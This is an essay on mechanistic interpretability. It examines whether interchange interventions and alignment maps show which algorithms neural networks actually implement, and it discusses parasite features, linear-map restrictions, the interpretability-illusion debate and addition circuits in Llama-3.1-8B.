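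They tested two algorithms. One combines the inputs with OR and with NAND (which is 0 only if both inputs are 1), then takes the AND of the results. The other checks for "B without A" and for "A without B", then takes the OR. They found 159 ways to match these algorithms to sets of units with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm.

They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and then for ways to read the units as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 readings each. A part can have many readings because a unit's activation often takes more than two values. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs can hold 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

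Of many trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the kind counted. The median number of matches rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in those with five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of matches, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may contain a working copy and a backup. A network with only two binary inputs also puts few constraints on any explanation. The matches with different algorithms are harder to dismiss. They are a bigger problem for the component reading than the theorem is, because a mechanist can't exclude them by rejecting translation.

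*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the belief that a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation may not be enough. The paper describes a case in which a symmetry of the network swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. A mechanist could reply that tracing the weights may provide the missing evidence, but this would be evidence beyond the match between network and algorithm.

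Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that algorithms and parts of networks match many-to-many. They ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, which doesn't require naming the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether linear functions convert one network's activations into the other's about as well as they convert activations between variants of the same network.

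They tried it on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high on this similarity measure. Different algorithms that began by sorting the list averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. So networks that give the same answers can differ detectably inside, and there can be something to discover even when many matches exist. But the comparison is linear, so it relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

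### The theorem as a guarantee of control

For any algorithm that solves the network's task, the theorem's proof shows how to make the network behave as though one of the algorithm's variables had changed. Geiger and colleagues count this in the theorem's favour because they tie explanation to control. They compare the theorem to other inferences from a system's successful behaviour to what is inside it, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

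The AND network shows that a successful intervention may reveal little about how a network works. A researcher can "set V to 0" on the input (1, 0) by setting the hidden units to (1, 1), and the answer changes to "true", as the odd algorithm predicts. But the map assigns this hidden vector to the combination of V = 0 and the input (1, 0) only because the vector gives the required answer. The intervention therefore doesn't help to explain why the network answers "false" when nobody interferes. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that some of the changes may be too complex to carry out or even calculate, and one might then hesitate to call the result a good explanation.

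Méloux and colleagues similarly mention that several explanations of the same network can be acceptable at once if explanations only have to support prediction and control. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison only partly fits networks, because researchers can remove part of a network. The XNOR circuit and M* respond differently when someone removes the gate that computes B1 or D1.

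This reply supports most of the realization reading. If a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, then finding a match adds almost nothing to knowing that the network solves the task. On this reply, mechanists are also right that the definition of implementation doesn't pick out working parts. Only the further condition on useful explanations, that the matched states be native to the system, depends on how the system is organized.

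### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers avoid triviality by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. The AND network shows why this helps. Under any linear map, the effect of a swap on the sum h1 + h2 depends only on the difference between the source and the base. Swapping V from (0, 0) into (1, 0) must therefore change the sum by the same amount as swapping it from (0, 1) into (1, 1), because in both cases only the first input differs, and it is 0 in the source and 1 in the base.

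The contrived algorithm requires the first swap to raise the sum from 1.28 to above 1.8, and the second to lower it from 1.88 to 1.8 or less. No linear map can do both. The rotation that matches V1 and V2 to the two inputs still works, so allowing only linear maps excludes the contrived algorithm and keeps the natural one.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that trained networks store their variables in a form that linear maps can find. This is an empirical claim with some support, because researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, grammar, factual recall and many other tasks. In the experiments with Pythia, the accuracy of rotations also followed the model's own performance more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did.

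Some small networks are counterexamples. In a case described by Geiger and colleagues, Róbert Csordás and others trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so no linear map can give each position its own coordinates.

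The evidence from large language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, as long as it assigns the variable two dimensions. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly.

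Researchers can't easily test whether a network encodes variables linearly by using a method that assumes it does. In the task with three pairs, the score of one algorithm under rotations rose and then fell in the later layers as training went on, while flexible maps still matched the algorithm almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have started with a linear encoding and later changed to a non-linear one. But flexible maps match almost anything, so their success is weak evidence for this. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network has, but allowing more flexible maps may lead them to find variables that it doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

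Anyone who allows only linear maps concedes something to mechanists. Linear maps are preferred because a network's layers work with weighted sums, so a fact about the network's operations now helps decide which matches count. But the restriction doesn't guarantee a component for each variable, since V1 and V2 still share both hidden units. The realization reading is still available, but it now requires the realizing states to take a form that later layers can easily read. *Parasite Features* also shows that linear maps still allow some spurious matches.

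### Keeping each variable in its own block

A mechanist might ask for a stricter limit, under which re-expressing the activations never mixes the parts that carry different variables. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a network's learned features divided into blocks, with one high-level variable for each block. One may re-express the values inside each block in any invertible way and then reorder the coordinates, keeping track of which block each belongs to. They prove that these changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, and that any other change destroys at least one.

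Their example of an unsafe change starts with two binary variables, X1 and X2, each in its own block, and replaces them with Y1 = XOR(X1, X2) and Y2 = X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1 instead of fixing Y1 at a constant, and recovering X1 requires both Y1 and Y2. The change preserves the causal match but not the separation into blocks. M* is related to the XNOR circuit in the same way.

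A mechanist could use this rule as a definition of implementation, though Zaghw and colleagues do not offer it as one. M* would then no longer implement the XNOR circuit, and the AND network would no longer match the odd algorithm. But if the blocks are single units or groups of units, the rule has a serious drawback. It also forbids the rotation that reveals V1 and V2, so the trained network that solves the task of the two pairs would lose its match too. The mechanist can avoid this by starting with directions as the blocks, but the theorem takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't help choose them.

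## Whether the network itself uses the variable that passes the test

Allowing only linear maps excludes the contrived algorithm for the AND network, but it can still admit variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features*, a November 2026 paper, shows how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network so that together they pass the interchange test. For a mechanist, such a variable is a false positive, because no part of the network plays the variable's role. It is less clear that it is a false positive for someone who takes a match to show only realization, or who thinks that implementing an algorithm just means matching it.

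### A unit that affects nothing

English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not gender. For example, we write "the key next to the counter is" but "the keys next to the counter are". Suppose a language model follows this rule using a direction in one of its layers, with "is" towards one end and "are" towards the other.

The thought experiment in *Parasite Features* adds one unit to this layer in a copy of the model. The unit holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves like the original on every input. Yet an alignment map can make gender appear to control the verb, with "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones.

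An example with two coordinates shows how this happens. Let g be the value of the extra unit and n the position along the number direction. Suppose the model writes "are" when n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so let n be −0.5 for both. A researcher runs the model on "The man next to the counter" and copies in something from a run on "The woman next to the counter".

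| Copied from the second run | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The extra unit | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The number direction | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Both | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The direction halfway between them | 0 | 0.5 | are |

For the last row, the researcher rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and swaps the new coordinate (g + n)/√2. Its value is higher by √2 for the woman, because g is higher by 2. Rotating back raises g and n by 1 each. The two inputs differ only in g, but the swap affects the verb only through n. *Parasite Features* calls the g direction a discriminative direction, the n direction a steering direction, and their combination a parasite feature.

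The extra unit is clearly not a component of how the model chooses verbs. Changing g alone never changes the verb, so the unit is idle, like the spare gate in M*. The number direction does affect the verb, but it doesn't respond to gender. The halfway direction is harder to exclude because it responds to gender and also changes the verb when a researcher gives it a value that a real input produces. Baumgartner and Casini warned of this case, in which influence never passes from the input through the part to the output in any single run. To exclude the halfway direction, a mechanist has to require that influence passes all the way through in at least one run.

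As with M*, whether the copy realizes anything depends on the definition of realization. If dependence on the variable is enough, g realizes gender, and so would any unit that merely records it. If a realizer must also have the variable's effects, nothing in the copy realizes the proposed variable, because g does not affect the verb. Geiger and colleagues would presumably also deny that g represents gender for this task, since they require the system to use the information. A match therefore establishes realization only under the first definition, which is so weak that the claim says little.

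### What the map needs

Swapping a single coordinate under a linear map always has the same form. The swap measures how far apart the source and the base are along one direction, r, and moves the base by that amount along another direction, w:

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w

A general linear map can use gender for r and number for w, and it can make w as long as necessary. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, so the direction has to lie between gender and number.

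*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must steer the output, and each group must be compact enough that swaps within it do not change the output. The two directions can be perpendicular and unrelated. The conditions for a rotation are stricter, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups. The groups must be far apart compared with how far a state has to move before the output changes. In the example, g lies 1 away from its midpoint and n only has to rise by a little over 0.5, so a rotation is enough.

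The theorem also needs the network to give the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs, a condition the paper does not list. This is necessary because copying a value from an input into a run on the same input changes nothing. The gender rule fails this condition because the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so we can reject the rule without an intervention. A parasite is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

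### Experiments on agreement and addition

The researchers tested both kinds of case with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates all the activations and then applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates. They made the swaps in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer takes as input and adds its output to.

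The researchers first tried to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, using only singular subjects. They fitted the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. For pairs of the same gender, they counted no change as success, which avoids the problem with ordinary runs. The map affected the verb strongly, and more than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so rotation, the standard method, found this parasite just as well.

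The second experiment tested the carry in two-digit addition, which a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed as a variable that a model might use. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of these sums right. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which involves a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. A successful swap removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not match this variable in Llama, but the more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, matched it on new sums, with the best results at layer 20.

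The map's success with shifts of 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses a carry, because maps can also be trained to make the carry produce shifts that no sensible method of addition would use. The researchers trained further maps to make the carry shift the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every one worked at least 96.6% of the time. With the map for shifts of 3, for example, removing the carry could turn 91 into 88.

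The researchers also moved the model's state to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only outside that region, along the perpendicular direction. In genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

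Finally, they removed the whole plane from Llama's state at that layer. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result alone does not prove that the plane is unused.

A parasite can pass a test on new words. In a third task, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A map made the topic, food or entertainment, push the answer towards negative or positive. It multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on test sentences whose nouns and adjectives did not occur in training.

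*Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful variable but not sufficient, even with linear maps or rotations. The argument is weakest in requiring the two directions to be "causally independent", which has no exact definition. The paper offers two signs of independence: either the directions concern unrelated features of the data, as gender and verb number do, or moving along one does not affect what the other does. The first sign is missing for the carry, because the carry is relevant to the tens digit. The case against the carry therefore depends on the geometry, the other shifts and the small effect of removing the plane. Llama may also have a carry variable in a non-linear form that these maps cannot find.

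### The earlier dispute over "illusions"

Researchers had argued about a similar problem three years earlier. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a swap can have the expected effect by opening a path that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
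- output = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 passes the input to the output. Unit h1 holds the input but has no effect on the output, and h2 could affect the output but is 0 for every input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping h3 changes the output to 5. Swapping the direction halfway between h1 and h2 instead changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5.

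Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a block of units that processes the result. Wang and colleagues had found that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for this position both in that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. Above 100%, the model on average gives the wrong name the higher score.

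| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights respond to | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction within the MLP greatly weakened the correct answer, but swapping the entire MLP slightly strengthened it. They concluded that the direction in the MLP was an illusion and the one in the residual stream was genuine.

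Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They pointed out that activations normally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so the direction of a genuine variable will often include some of this variation. They argued that even h3 counts as an illusion by the check in the last row of the table. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

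That figure depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1 first, as a swap along a direction requires, gives an output of 5, so h3 passes. But the halfway direction then passes too, because this small network's output weights respond to only one direction, and the check cannot distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since a rotation of the hidden units can give the halfway direction the role of h3. They add that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's units with the residual stream.

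The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues obtained similar scores, 4% and 70%, and regard the lower score as a failure to find anything. They also criticize an experiment on factual recall for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about low scores. Several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a direction can matter even if it does not change the answer by itself.

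The contrast between the whole MLP and one direction within it is good evidence that GPT-2 does not use that direction. But few researchers would have accepted a score of 4% as a match, so the example left open whether a variable with a high score could also go unused. The addition experiment in *Parasite Features* suggests that it can. A parasite also does not need directions that later weights ignore. A model may use a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses its number direction whenever subjects are plural. Wu and colleagues' defence of directions that later weights ignore therefore does not cover parasites.

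### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Other results suggest that networks use many of the variables located in them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such variables help predict when a language model will answer correctly. One of their methods intervenes on the model to check whether it realizes the algorithm's key variables on a given input. The other predicts correctness from the variables' values. The tasks included manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, both methods predicted correctness better than methods that ignored the causal role of the features they used.

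Geiger and colleagues describe one of these tasks, in which the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The unfamiliar inputs give the price in another currency, such as Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it fits the new input into the algorithm it already has.

A parasite should help little with such predictions, because the model's answers do not depend on it. But this evidence is indirect, since a variable the model doesn't use can still happen to correlate with its success, and an advantage across many tasks does not show that the model uses any particular one. Prediction also reveals little about whether a variable corresponds to a separate part of the network. In the AND network, V1 would help predict the answers even though it has no unit of its own.

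### Addition in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to identifying working parts. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the carry experiment, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It finds that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though the model represents months in a circle and could have moved around that circle instead. The model uses the same adding machinery for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

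Distributed alignment search first suggested that the MLP in layer 18 combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Just before the MLP, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95% of the time. After it, accuracy for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work.

The researchers then made swaps between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce "February", and such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a question about months into a sum made the model output the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The swaps also explained some of Llama's mistakes. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying from questions it answered wrongly still produced the correct total,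 such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

The model represents a total by its position on several circles. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so this circle records the last digit. A circle with period 2 records whether the total is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons, the units of the MLP, whose outgoing weights point into the directions that hold the total. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead reduced accuracy to 86%.

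They could also describe what the neurons do. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number of steps. The neurons fall into groups, and each group writes to the circle whose period matches the group's pattern of activity. Zeroing the two neurons for odd and even totals made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

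This is good evidence that the 28 neurons are components of a mechanism. They have definite locations, respond to the right inputs, write to the directions that hold the total, and are necessary for most correct answers. The total is less localized, because a set of directions in the residual stream holds it rather than any one neuron. The search found this variable, but it took the work on the neurons to show which parts compute it.

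The study's swaps between tasks used directions learned from both tasks, so they do not show that directions learned only from addition work on other tasks. The study also steered the other tasks with directions learned from addition alone, a cleaner test, but this required amplifying the signal tenfold. It probably missed some neurons for larger periods, and it did not trace how Llama converts the total to a month.

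Feucht and colleagues did not look for a carry. But if Llama adds by combining positions on circles, it may not need a separate carry variable. That would explain why rotations fail to find one, and it would make it more plausible that the more flexible match is parasitic.

### Single neurons as parts

The Llama result fits with other work that suggests single neurons are more useful as parts than many researchers had thought. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

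This finding helps the mechanist's case, because it suggests researchers can trace a computation through a network's own units. But a neuron with a clear role may share that role with many others. Llama uses at least 28 neurons to add, and none of them holds the total on its own. So even if every unit is easy to interpret, a variable can still be represented only by a direction across many units.

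### Further tests for a working part

One can often detect a parasite by checking whether its two directions vary together in ordinary runs. In the gender example, g differs between the man and the woman but n does not, so n cannot be passing on information about gender. A related check is to swap the whole space that contains the direction. This has no effect in the gender example. In GPT-2, it had none of the expected effect in the MLP but worked well in the residual stream.

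The two inputs should differ only in the variable of interest, or other differences could affect the result. For the carry, 20 + 61 = 81 and 27 + 64 = 91 are a good pair, because the numbers being added have the same tens digits and the answers have the same last digit. If the plane in Llama holds a carry that the model uses, copying the entire plane from the first sum into the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. The pattern of answers across the plane suggests that the answer would stay at 91.

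Tracing the connecting weights gives more direct evidence. The extra gender unit has no outgoing weights, so the network can't be using it. A direction in the residual stream is harder to trace because every later layer can read it. Researchers have to show which units set the direction and which later units respond to it. Feucht and colleagues did much of the work of finding the units that set the direction for Llama's totals, but left finding the units that respond to it for later work.

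Transfer is a useful test only if the new inputs are different enough. The sentiment parasite worked on new words in the same kind of sentence, so changing only the vocabulary was too easy a test. Changing the format or the task is a harder test.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes a strict test of this kind. Shan took the change in a model's state between finding the number after 3 and finding the number before it, and added this change to the state for finding the letter after "i". If the change carries the operation, the answer should move from "j" towards "h". Shan compared the result with the effects of changes from the wrong operation and of 32 random directions of the same size. Of 36 planned combinations of prompt, domains and operations, one passed on both sets of data, in one model. Many of the others never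 reached the causal test because the model could not do the basic tasks reliably enough, so the low number is not evidence that operations rarely transfer.

Finally, researchers can look for the part by a method that does not use the learned map. The name task in GPT-2 is a better example of this than the 28 neurons in Llama, which Feucht and colleagues chose using the learned directions. Wang and colleagues had identified the heads that pass on the name's position before anyone searched for a direction. When Wu and colleagues later ran distributed alignment search on the heads of layer 8, leaving out one at a time, the score fell most without head 6 or head 10, both of which Wang and colleagues had identified. But swaps on any single head scored 0%, and swaps on heads 6 and 10 together scored below 20%. The two methods agree on which heads matter most, but a larger group of heads seems to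 carry the name's position.
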